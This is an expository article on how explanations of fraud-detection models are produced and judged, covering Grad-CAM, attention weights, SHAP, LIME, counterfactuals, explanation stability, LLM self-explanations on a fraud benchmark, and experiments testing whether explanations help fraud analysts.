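Deep networks can make accounting figures hard to trace even when the input contains no text. *Financial Fraud Identification and Interpretability Study for Listed Companies* (Li, 2024), a Xiamen University thesis that appeared online in December 2025, used a convolutional network, a type developed for images, to predict which of 1,436 Chinese companies would commit fraud in 2022. Li arranged each company's 283 indicators for 2010 to 2021 as a greyscale image with one row per year.

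The network's first layer moves small filters across the picture. Each filter takes a block of three years and three neighbouring indicators, multiplies the nine values by nine weights and adds them up. One block might cover the current ratio, the quick ratio and the cash ratio for 2015 to 2017. These indicators are neighbours only because Li placed them side by side, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. Another order would have produced different sums. Three more layers of filters then combine these sums, after which a value no longer belongs to any one ratio or year.

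Li explained scores with Grad-CAM, which estimates which areas of the last filter layer affect a score most and stretches the result over the original picture as a heat map. For Guanong, an agricultural company with a predicted fraud probability of 97%, the brightest areas were cash flow, social responsibility, governance and per-share figures. Regulators found that a subsidiary had altered cotton-trading documents. Guanong had overstated both revenue and costs by 353 million yuan in its 2021 report and by 1.728 billion yuan in the first half of 2022.

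Li considers this a good match, but headings like "cash flow" and "governance" would fit most frauds. Overstating revenue and costs by the same amount also leaves earnings per share unchanged. Li instead connects the bright per-share area with a 2018 disclosure about Guanong's dependence on its controlling shareholder. There are so many facts about a company that one can find a plausible explanation for almost any bright area. Li acknowledges that the stretching blurs the map too much to show whether a particular indicator in a particular year is suspicious.

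The network's AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence that it found real signs of fraud. Only 69 of the companies were fraudulent. Li created about 1,300 artificial frauds by blending the data of real ones, and only then divided the sample into training and test sets. On average, only about ten of the 205 frauds in the test set would have been real companies. The rest were blends, often of companies in the training set.

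### Are attention weights explanations?

Craja and colleagues suggest that auditors use attention weights to find "red-flag" sentences. They took the ten sentences with the highest weights from each of 200 fraudulent reports, and the top quarter of these had weights above 0.067. The program highlights any sentence above that threshold as "extra important". Craja and colleagues assume that managers will find it harder to manipulate sentences than single words.

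*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain anything in the same type of network, using film reviews, news articles and medical records. It first compared the weights with more direct measures of influence, such as how much the output changes when one word is removed, and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. For film reviews, the correlation with a measure based on small changes to the input was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words, it was about 0.65.

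They then kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for different weights on the words that gave the same result. In one negative film review, most of the weight was on the word "waste". After they moved it to "was", the score was still 0.01. An auditor shown the second version would get a different idea of which word mattered.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that nobody had trained a network to produce those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted them by hand, separately for each text, whereas the original weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one, but they found the evidence on weak correlations convincing.

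In one of their own tests, they gave every word the same weight. On news articles the network did almost as well as before, so its attention weights could not have explained much. On medical records, where the task was to identify patients with diabetes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then passed the learned weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model's F1 score was 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to imitate the original's predictions using different attention. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words were useful.

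Much of the disagreement about attention is over what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention can point to useful words, but an auditor who writes "the model flagged this report because of this sentence" is making the stronger claim that the sentence caused the flag. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that no theory has settled the debate.

One can at least remove the sentence and see whether the score falls. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation and uses this kind of test on court cases. In earlier work described in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found that setting the highest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, although words with high weights generally mattered more than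 those with low ones.

There are further reasons for caution with annual reports. The weights always add up to 1, so even a report with no fraud has ten highest-weighted sentences. A high weight does not show whether a sentence raised or lowered the score. The numbers for each sentence already include information from the surrounding sentences when the network assigns the weights, so the highlighted sentence may not be the one that mattered. The weights also cover only the text, while the flag may have come mainly from the financial inputs.

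### Equally good models with different reasons

Each explanation so far has concerned one model, but many models usually fit the same data well. Breiman (2001) called this the "Rashomon" effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

In a hypothetical sample with ten fraudulent companies, seven of the ten have both high receivables and high accruals, one has only high receivables, one has only high accruals, and one looks normal. A rule based on receivables catches eight frauds, and so does a rule based on accruals. If both rules also raise the same number of false alarms, the developer has no reason in the data to prefer either. Yet the choice determines what reason seven companies are given for being flagged, and whether two others are flagged at all.

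Having few cases makes the problem worse, because one more fraud with high receivables would change the outcome. The results that Craja and colleagues report suggest that their test set contained about 60 frauds. If a model catches 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so many models that work quite differently would be hard to tell apart. Li had 69 fraudulent companies and 3,396 input values for each. Many combinations of these values will separate the 69 companies from the rest, and the artificial companies add no new evidence about which combination is right.

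Even the random starting values used in training can change the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times with different starting values. The attention weights stayed much the same on short film reviews but varied considerably on the medical records of patients without diabetes.

Craja and colleagues also compared the words that their random forest and their network used as signs of fraud. They identified these words with LIME, a post hoc method, for the forest and with attention weights for the network. Only fifteen words appeared on both lists, among them "government", "certain" and "gross". The forest's list included "aerospace", "pilotless" and "armourgroup", which suggest an industry or even a particular company. The network's included "cost", "acquisition" and "property". Part of the difference may come from the explanation methods, since the comparison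 changed both the model and the method.

When an auditor records "flagged because of receivables", that reason applies only to the current fitted model. After retraining, the same accounts may get the same score for a different reason.

### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can produce explanations for its decisions in ordinary sentences. In AuditFraudBench, published in June 2026, Liu, He and colleagues tested how good such explanations are, using SEC enforcement cases against 84 companies. In one task, the models classified the type of fraud from a description of the misconduct, using five categories such as revenue timing and expense deferral.

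GPT-5.5 did best, with 52.2% correct. Always choosing revenue timing, the most common category, would have scored 37%. The models only had to categorise the misconduct, because the description already included what the company had done. GPT-5.5 recognised only 35% of the cases of narrative distortion, meaning misleading statements and omissions. DeepSeek-V4-flash classified all of these cases as revenue timing.

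Some of these errors are debatable. In one case, two newspapers owned by the Tribune Company had inflated their circulation figures through "fictitious sales". The expected answer was narrative distortion, because circulation is not an item in the accounts. GPT-5.5 chose revenue timing, which the benchmark defines as including fictitious sales.

In another task, the models received only passages from the companies' original reports and had to classify each as misleading or not. All 294 passages were misleading, but GPT-5.5 identified just 4.1% of them, and the best model, a version of Qwen, identified 24.5%. Some passages contained little evidence of fraud. Tribune's passage reported a 2% rise in revenue and did not mention circulation, so even an experienced auditor could not have found the fraud from that text. Since the test had no honest passages, a model that always answered "misleading"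 would have scored 100%.

The written reasons were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Premier Financial Bancorp had hidden loan losses and recorded fictitious loans. GPT-5.5 correctly called its report misleading, but only because the passage listed 332 million dollars in loans and just 62 million in total assets. Liu, He and colleagues suspect that the model might have found nothing wrong if the figures had been consistent. Their automatic scoring of explanations is less informative because it counts words shared with a reference answer. In the fraud-type task, that answer is mostly a list of the laws the company broke.

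A language model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly computing a likely next word. No separate step looks up which internal values led to the verdict and reports them. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the instructions list the verdict before the explanation, so a model that answers in that order writes an explanation to fit a verdict it has already given. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and these can affect the answer, but they may leave out what decided it.

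Using attention weights to understand a language model runs into the difficulties described above. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models instructed not to use a certain word. Attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same when the models avoided the word (0.012) as when they used it (0.011).

In the Premier case, the mismatch between assets and loans may have led to GPT-5.5's verdict. The explanation would then accurately describe how the model reached its verdict but still miss the fraud. Another model might write a convincing paragraph about hidden loan losses because it recognised the bank's name from its training data. An auditor could confirm that paragraph against the loan files without learning how the model would judge a bank that wasn't in its training data.

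## Post hoc explanations and whether they are faithful to the model

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods run the model on altered versions of a case and work out an explanation from the resulting scores, so they can be used even when nobody can follow the model's own calculation. The forest of three trees from the previous section is small enough to show all three methods by hand. It flagged the invented company because its score of 0.60 was above the threshold of 0.5.

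### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP uses a formula from game theory that Shapley used in 1953 to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between a case's score and a baseline score.

A convenient baseline here is a company in which nothing changed, with indices of 1 and accruals of zero. The forest gives that company 0.13, so SHAP has to divide 0.47 among receivables, sales growth and accruals. It does so in three steps:

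1. Run the model on every combination of inputs in which each input has either the flagged company's value or the baseline value. Three inputs make eight combinations.
2. Put the inputs in some order, switch them one by one from the baseline value to the company's value, and record how much each switch changes the score.
3. Do this for every possible order and average the changes for each input.

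| Order of switching | Receivables | Sales growth | Accruals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables, sales, accruals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Receivables, accruals, sales | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sales, receivables, accruals | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Sales, accruals, receivables | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Accruals, receivables, sales | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Accruals, sales, receivables | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **0.25** | **0.12** | **0.10** |

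The order matters because the inputs interact. This company's accruals raise the score only if its receivables index is already high, so they add 0.20 when they come after receivables and nothing when they come before.

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. Let *n* be the number of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the score when the inputs in the set *S* have the case's own values and the others have baseline values. The SHAP value of input *i* is

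φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair.

Each extra input doubles the number of combinations. The 28 amounts in the American dataset would require 268 million, so programs usually take shortcuts. Tree ensembles have a fast exact method. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this method takes under 50 milliseconds for a European bank's ensemble of 250 trees. The bank allows 200 milliseconds to process a card payment. For deep networks, programs generally have to use estimates.

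If the model is a weighted sum, the formula reduces to each input's weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. The last column of the M-score table is therefore already a SHAP explanation of that score, with the unchanged company as the baseline.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to fit a simple formula to a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case:

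1. The program makes altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a report or changing some of the ratios.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Close copies count more.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the scores. The coefficients are the explanation.

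With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

For the small forest, the eight combinations from the SHAP calculation can serve as the altered copies. The coefficients then depend on how quickly a copy's weight falls as more of its inputs switch to the baseline.

| Effect of each switched input on a copy's weight | Receivables | Sales growth | Accruals |
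|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Cuts it to almost nothing | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every row is a correct fit to the same forest. With the middle setting, the fitted formula gives the flagged company 0.59, close to its true score of 0.60, but it gives the unchanged company −0.10, which is not a possible score. The "local" in the method's name means that the formula approximates the forest only near the company being explained, so a reader who applied the coefficients to a different company could be badly wrong.

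Larger models have too many combinations to try, so LIME draws altered copies at random, and two runs can give different coefficients for the same case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty this sampling introduces.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields exact SHAP values if the weights follow a particular formula. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement, so its coefficients need not add up to the difference between the two companies' scores. In the middle row they add up to 0.69, but the difference is 0.47.

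### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. The analyst decides which inputs may change and how to measure the distance between two cases. A program then searches for the closest altered case that the model does not flag. Running the model on that case confirms that the change alters the outcome.

The forest would no longer flag the invented company if its receivables index fell from 1.33 to 1.30, its sales index from 1.25 to 1.20, or its accruals from 0.05 to 0.04. The change in receivables is the smallest in percentage terms, at 2.5%, but the change in accruals is the smallest in absolute terms, at 0.01.

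The change in receivables is 2.5 million euros. If, before the end of the year, customers had paid that much more of the 100 million they owed, the forest would not have flagged the company. This explanation is exactly true of the forest, but it would not help an auditor find a false sale of 40 million.

Customers may find counterfactuals more useful. In an example by Mestre and colleagues, a cardholder learns that the bank would have let a payment through if it had been under £120 and the shop had been in the cardholder's home country. They recommend SHAP for every payment and counterfactuals for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. This recommendation is informed opinion, based on ratings they assigned to each method themselves rather than on tests. A bank may also hesitate to send such messages because they reveal its limits to fraudsters.

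### One score and two exact answers

The SHAP calculation above used one company as the baseline. Analysts more often average over many companies, which they can do in two ways that give different results when inputs are related.

Suppose a model uses only ratio A as its score, and ratio B is a perfect copy of A, as with the receivables index and the change in the number of days customers take to pay. Both ratios are 0.4 for the company in question and average zero across all companies.

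To divide the score, SHAP estimates the model's output when only B is known. **Interventional SHAP** sets B to 0.4 and draws A from the whole dataset, as if the two were independent, which gives an average score of zero. **Conditional SHAP** uses only companies whose B is 0.4. All of them also have an A of 0.4, so the average score is 0.4.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither known | 0 | 0 |
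| Score with only A known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score with only B known | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score with both known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **SHAP value of A** | **0.4** | **0.2** |
| **SHAP value of B** | **0** | **0.2** |

Interventional and conditional SHAP are both exact, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the different questions they address. Interventional SHAP measures how setting an input to a different value would change the prediction, while conditional SHAP measures how observing the input changes the expected prediction.

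Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar case with yes-or-no inputs to prove that, in the conditional version, an input can get credit even if the model never uses it. They consider this a flaw and argue for the interventional version. In their view, an explanation should account for the model's computation, and anyone can change one input to that computation without changing the others, even if the facts behind the inputs always change together.

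*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. Interventional SHAP runs the model on cases that never occur, such as a company whose receivables index has jumped while its customers pay as quickly as before. As with the shuffled inputs described earlier, the model's scores for such companies are weak evidence, and so are the SHAP values computed from them.

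Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think each version is right for its own purpose, and they ran an experiment for each. One used a logistic regression that predicted defaults on peer-to-peer loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which credits only inputs that the model uses. In the other, they simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes determining the response. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credits genes that the model passed over in favour of closely related ones.

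An auditor who wants to know which figure caused a flag should therefore use interventional values. Conditional values suit a researcher who wants to know what fraudulent companies have in common. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional values can also help reveal whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic that its developers excluded from its inputs.

A reader cannot tell from the name SHAP alone which version an analyst used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then suggested estimating them as if the inputs were independent, which gives interventional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a catalogue of at least four different "Shapley values" for explaining models. A reader who doesn't know the version cannot tell from a value of 0.2 for payment days whether the model uses that input at all.

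### What the theorems prove

People often defend SHAP by pointing to a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a score meets these conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the shares and the baseline add up to the model's score.
- **Missingness:** an input that is marked as missing gets nothing.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

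The theorem assumes that somebody has already chosen *v*, which defines the score when only some inputs are known. It holds for both columns of the table above, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The missingness condition covers only inputs that the analyst has marked as absent, so it does not apply to B, which was present even though the model ignored it.

Some properties that users might want from an explanation are incompatible. Suppose one model's score is input A, another's is input B, and the two inputs are equal for every real company. Both models then give every real company the same score, so a method that looks only at those scores must explain the models identically. But a method that assigns nothing to unused inputs, and whose shares add up to the score, must explain them differently. For a company that scores 0.4, it must assign the whole 0.4 to A in the first model and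 to B in the second.

This proof assumes that B is a perfect copy and that the shares add up. It does not depend on Shapley's formula, so a better algorithm would not help. If the two ratios differ slightly for some companies, the strict contradiction disappears, but any method then has to use those few differences to tell the models apart.

Shares that add up also cannot show how a small change in an input would affect the score. In the previous section, slightly slower sales growth raised the forest's score for a company like the invented one but with a receivables index of 1.25. That company's SHAP value for sales growth, compared with the unchanged company, is +0.03, so a reader might conclude that slightly slower growth would lower the score. The score falls only when the sales index is cut much further, to 1.1 or below.

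If a model has a single input, local accuracy forces that input's share to equal the score minus the baseline, whether the score is rising or falling at that point. For any method with this property, the shares alone are therefore not always enough to determine whether a slightly lower input would have raised or lowered the score.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares SHAP with a standard from logic, under which an input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that is sufficient for the prediction. Suppose a bank flags every payment that is foreign or large, and that all four combinations of foreign or domestic and large or small are equally common. A small foreign payment is flagged because it is foreign, so its amount is irrelevant by this standard, but SHAP still gives the amount a nonzero score.

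SHAP nevertheless assigns −0.125 to the small amount and +0.375 to the foreign location, counting a flag as 1. The negative value correctly reflects that a small amount lowers the chance of a flag on average, since the bank flags three quarters of all payments but only half of the small ones. But an investigator would be wrong to tell the customer that the small amount had counted in their favour, because the bank would have flagged this payment at any amount.

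### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. It is stable if it changes little when the data sample, the random seed or the settings change. An explanation can have either property without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

If the developer retrains the model whose score was ratio A, and the new version uses ratio B, a perfect copy of A, all the scores stay the same. Interventional SHAP now attributes the whole 0.4 to B instead of A, which is faithful but not stable. Conditional SHAP gives each ratio 0.2 both times, so it is stable but does not show which ratio the model uses. Stability alone is not enough, since a program that printed "high receivables" beside every flag would be stable without explaining any of them.

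Researchers often measure stability with Kendall's *W*, which compares several rankings of the same inputs. For *m* rankings of *n* inputs,

*W* = 12 × *Q* / (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*)).

To get *Q*, one adds up each input's ranks, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. If all the rankings are identical, *W* is 1. Unrelated rankings give 1/*m* on average, which is 0.33 for three rankings and 0.01 for a hundred, so a value of 0.9 is less impressive from three rankings than from a hundred.

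To test faithfulness, researchers usually replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. If those inputs are the ones that matter, the score should fall much more than when researchers replace the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

### A result that did not last

In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin (2026) tested the consistency of SHAP explanations on a public dataset of 590,540 card transactions. Uddin drew 30 samples of 200 transactions and ranked the inputs by SHAP value in each. The rankings agreed almost perfectly for boosted trees (*W* = 0.99) but much less for an LSTM (*W* = 0.50), a network that processes a sequence step by step. Uddin concluded that a bank could use the boosted trees' explanations in its model documentation but should be cautious with the LSTM's.

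A graph network, which links related transactions, scored a perfect 1.00. But its explanations ranked 64 internal numbers, none of which represented a fact about the payment. An investigator would have got the same list every time and could not have checked anything on it.

Uddin has since revised the study, and the finding about the LSTM no longer appears. The new text, dated 3 December 2026, appears under the title of another paper, Uddin's *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026). This time Uddin trained the models on earlier transactions and tested them on later ones, gave the LSTM each card's recent history, and used a different SHAP-type method for the networks.

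| December 2026 results | Boosted trees | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision averaged over all levels of recall | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| *W* across samples of 500 transactions | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| *W* across three retrained models | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Overlap of the ten top inputs after small random changes to the data | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Share of a fraud case's score that disappears when the ten top inputs are replaced | 56% | 38% |

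The LSTM now does best on every measure of stability. Uddin changed the data split, the inputs, the explanation method and the sample size together, so nobody can tell which change produced the new result. The April figure of 0.50 described one particular setup and would not have given a bank a good reason to choose its model.

In the replacement test, explanations were more faithful for the boosted trees than for the LSTM. The ten inputs given as reasons accounted for only about half of an alert's score from the boosted trees, and less from the LSTM. Replacing ten random inputs out of 445 removed only about 2% of either model's score, so both explanations do identify inputs that matter. Uddin cautions that replacing values can produce payments that could not exist. The two models also needed different explanation methods, which may account for part of the gap between them.

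The overlap of 0.65 means about two of the ten top inputs changed when Uddin added random noise equal to 1% of each input's usual variation. Trees are prone to this because their scores jump at each cut-off, so a payment just above a cut-off can get a different explanation from one just below it.

A repeatable explanation also does not mean that the model is right. In a further analysis, which Uddin calls exploratory, the LSTM's explanations were more repeatable for flagged payments than for others, whether or not the flagged payments were fraudulent.

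### Stable at the top and unstable in the middle

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) looked more closely at retraining, using a model that predicts credit card defaults. Their data covered 30,000 customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom failed to make the next month's payment. They trained 100 boosted ensembles with the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked 79 inputs in each model by the total size of their SHAP values across all customers.

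Overall agreement was very high, with a *W* of 0.9775. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. The least important inputs also kept nearly the same ranks. But an input that recorded whether the customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

A high *W* can therefore hide large changes in the ranks of individual inputs. Lin and Wang advise lenders to examine an input with an unstable rank closely before giving it to a customer as a reason for a refusal. Their ranks describe all customers together, and the main reason for one customer's score may well be an input from the middle of the ranking, where ranks are unstable. They also varied only the random seed, and a bank that retrains on new data would probably see larger changes.

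### When methods disagree

Different methods can also disagree about the same model. In the April version of the study, Uddin explained one LSTM with two SHAP programs, one built for deep networks and one that works with any model. On 200 transactions, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.49. Both programs estimate the same kind of quantity, so the difference came from how they estimate it.

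*Financial Statement Fraud Detection Through an Integrated Machine Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) compared SHAP, LIME and counterfactual tests on the accounts of 132 Mongolian companies. For a random forest, all three methods indicated that more debt raised the score and a higher profit margin lowered it. They differed on the direction of the cash ratio's effect, with SHAP giving −0.011, LIME +0.008 and the counterfactual test +0.011.

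The study still reports a high degree of consistency, because the SHAP and LIME weights never differ by more than 0.05. But the largest SHAP weight in the comparison is 0.049, so a method that gave every ratio a weight of zero would also have passed this test.

A more basic problem is that the study may have the signs backwards. It codes fraudulent accounts as 0 and honest ones as 1, and explanation software normally explains the score for class 1. If that happened here, a positive weight would mean that a ratio made the company look *more* honest, and readers could take an explanation that is faithful to the model to mean the opposite. The raw data are consistent with this. The companies labelled fraudulent had median debts of 30% of their assets, compared with 49% for the others, yet the study concludes that debt is a warning sign of fraud. The same error would affect all three methods,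 so their agreement about debt doesn't rule it out.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. For the three-tree forest, SHAP attributes about half of the difference from an unchanged company to receivables, while a counterfactual may mention only accruals. An auditor who can choose among several correct explanations may then pick the one that best suits a conclusion already reached. Choosing the method, version and baseline before looking at any cases removes that option.

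### When an approximate explanation is enough

Defenders of these methods admit that the explanations are approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, and they suggest measuring how well it does so and showing users the result.

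An example using LIME shows how useful a rough explanation can be. A classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

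Exact weights were unnecessary here because an irrelevant word appeared near the top of the list, and anyone could then count how often it occurred. Fraud models have the same weakness. Some text models recognised companies by name, and an approximate list with a company's name near the top would have been enough to expose the problem.

Defenders of post hoc explanations have a good case when an explanation only suggests where to look. A developer looking for mistakes, or a validator checking whether the main inputs make sense, can tolerate errors in the weights the explanation assigns. The UK's audit regulator also accepts approximate explanations. Experiments with fraud analysts are needed to show whether these explanations help them review alerts.

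The case for post hoc explanations is weaker when the explanation serves as the evidence, as when a bank tells a customer why it blocked a payment or an auditor records why an entry was selected. If the ten reasons given account for half of an alert, the customer cannot contest the other half. Developers can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so a reviewer who has the explanations but not the model cannot rely on them.

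In such cases, a narrower statement is safer than "receivables caused the flag", which depends on the method, the baseline and the choice between two versions of SHAP. An example is "with a receivables index of 1.30, this version of the model would not have flagged the company". This doesn't depend on those choices, and anyone who has the saved model and the company's figures can check it by rerunning the model.

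## Whether explanations help people who review fraud alerts

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person reading it. If an analyst has already noticed that a card's billing and shipping addresses are in different countries, an explanation that lists "address mismatch" first adds nothing. An explanation helps a reviewer if it leads to better decisions than the model's score alone, or equally good decisions in less time.

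A test of whether explanations help reviewers has to compare reviewers who see a score and an explanation with reviewers who see only the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, criticise a study of anaesthetists for lacking this comparison. One group of doctors had a model and SHAP explanations, and the other had neither, so the benefit may have come entirely from the model.

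An explanation that people like is also not necessarily useful. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), analysts looking for money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money) found SHAP charts slow to read. They preferred summaries written by a language model, such as "a sudden spike in inflows", and said these helped them form a first view of an alert sooner. This is encouraging, but it is the analysts' own impression rather than a measurement of their decisions.

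### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) measured fraud analysts' decisions directly. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with a different design. Both teams worked with the same three professional analysts and the random forest that an online merchant was already using. The merchant approves most low-scoring payments automatically and rejects those with very high scores. Analysts review the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

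The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the addresses and the card's history. In the second stage they also saw the model's score. In the last stage they saw the score and the six inputs that mattered most to it, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each tree and credits each input with the changes in the average score at the splits that use it. Every stage used new payments.

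| What analysts saw (2021) | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

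Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time. When the analysts saw only the model's score, they did barely better than that. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations as statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues themselves reported that it was not.

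### Measuring mistakes in money

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although a merchant loses far more from a missed fraud than from a blocked sale of the same value. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure they call percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. They based its values on sales data and on conversations with the analysts:

- An honest sale is worth four times its price, because the customer's later purchases are worth three times as much again.
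- Blocking an honest sale costs 0.8 times its price. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).
- Missing a fraud costs three times its price, which includes the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

The formula is

regret = (0.8 × blocked honest sales + 3 × missed frauds) / (4 × all honest sales),

with each item measured in dollars.

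Suppose two analysts each review the same 20 payments of 100 dollars, three of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 17 × 400 = 6,800 dollars. Anna blocks two honest payments and misses one fraud, which costs 2 × 80 + 300 = 460 dollars, a regret of 6.8%. Ben approves everything and misses all three frauds, which costs 900 dollars, a regret of 13.2%. Both were right 85% of the time, but Ben's mistakes cost almost twice as much.

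### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments and used 500 payments for each condition. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they normally do. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would decide correctly but take ten minutes.

They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs picked at random from the model. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time stamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

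| What analysts saw (2022) | Regret | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
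| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment, about 22 of them because they escalated fewer cases. It also made them more accurate because they blocked fewer legitimate payments, but they didn't catch more frauds, so regret hardly changed.

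Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions. SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. The analysts also made no better decisions with real explanations than with fake ones.

The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations than with the score alone. But each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

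### Why the results differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that their study design is more realistic. Analysts used to 15% fraud may judge badly when half the payments in a study are fraudulent, and accuracy does not measure how much mistakes cost.

But the benefit found in the 2021 experiment would remain if only the fraud rate changed, to 15%. With the same error rates, accuracy would rise from 72% with the score to 79% with SHAP. If all payments had the same value, regret would fall from 13.8% to 11.5%.

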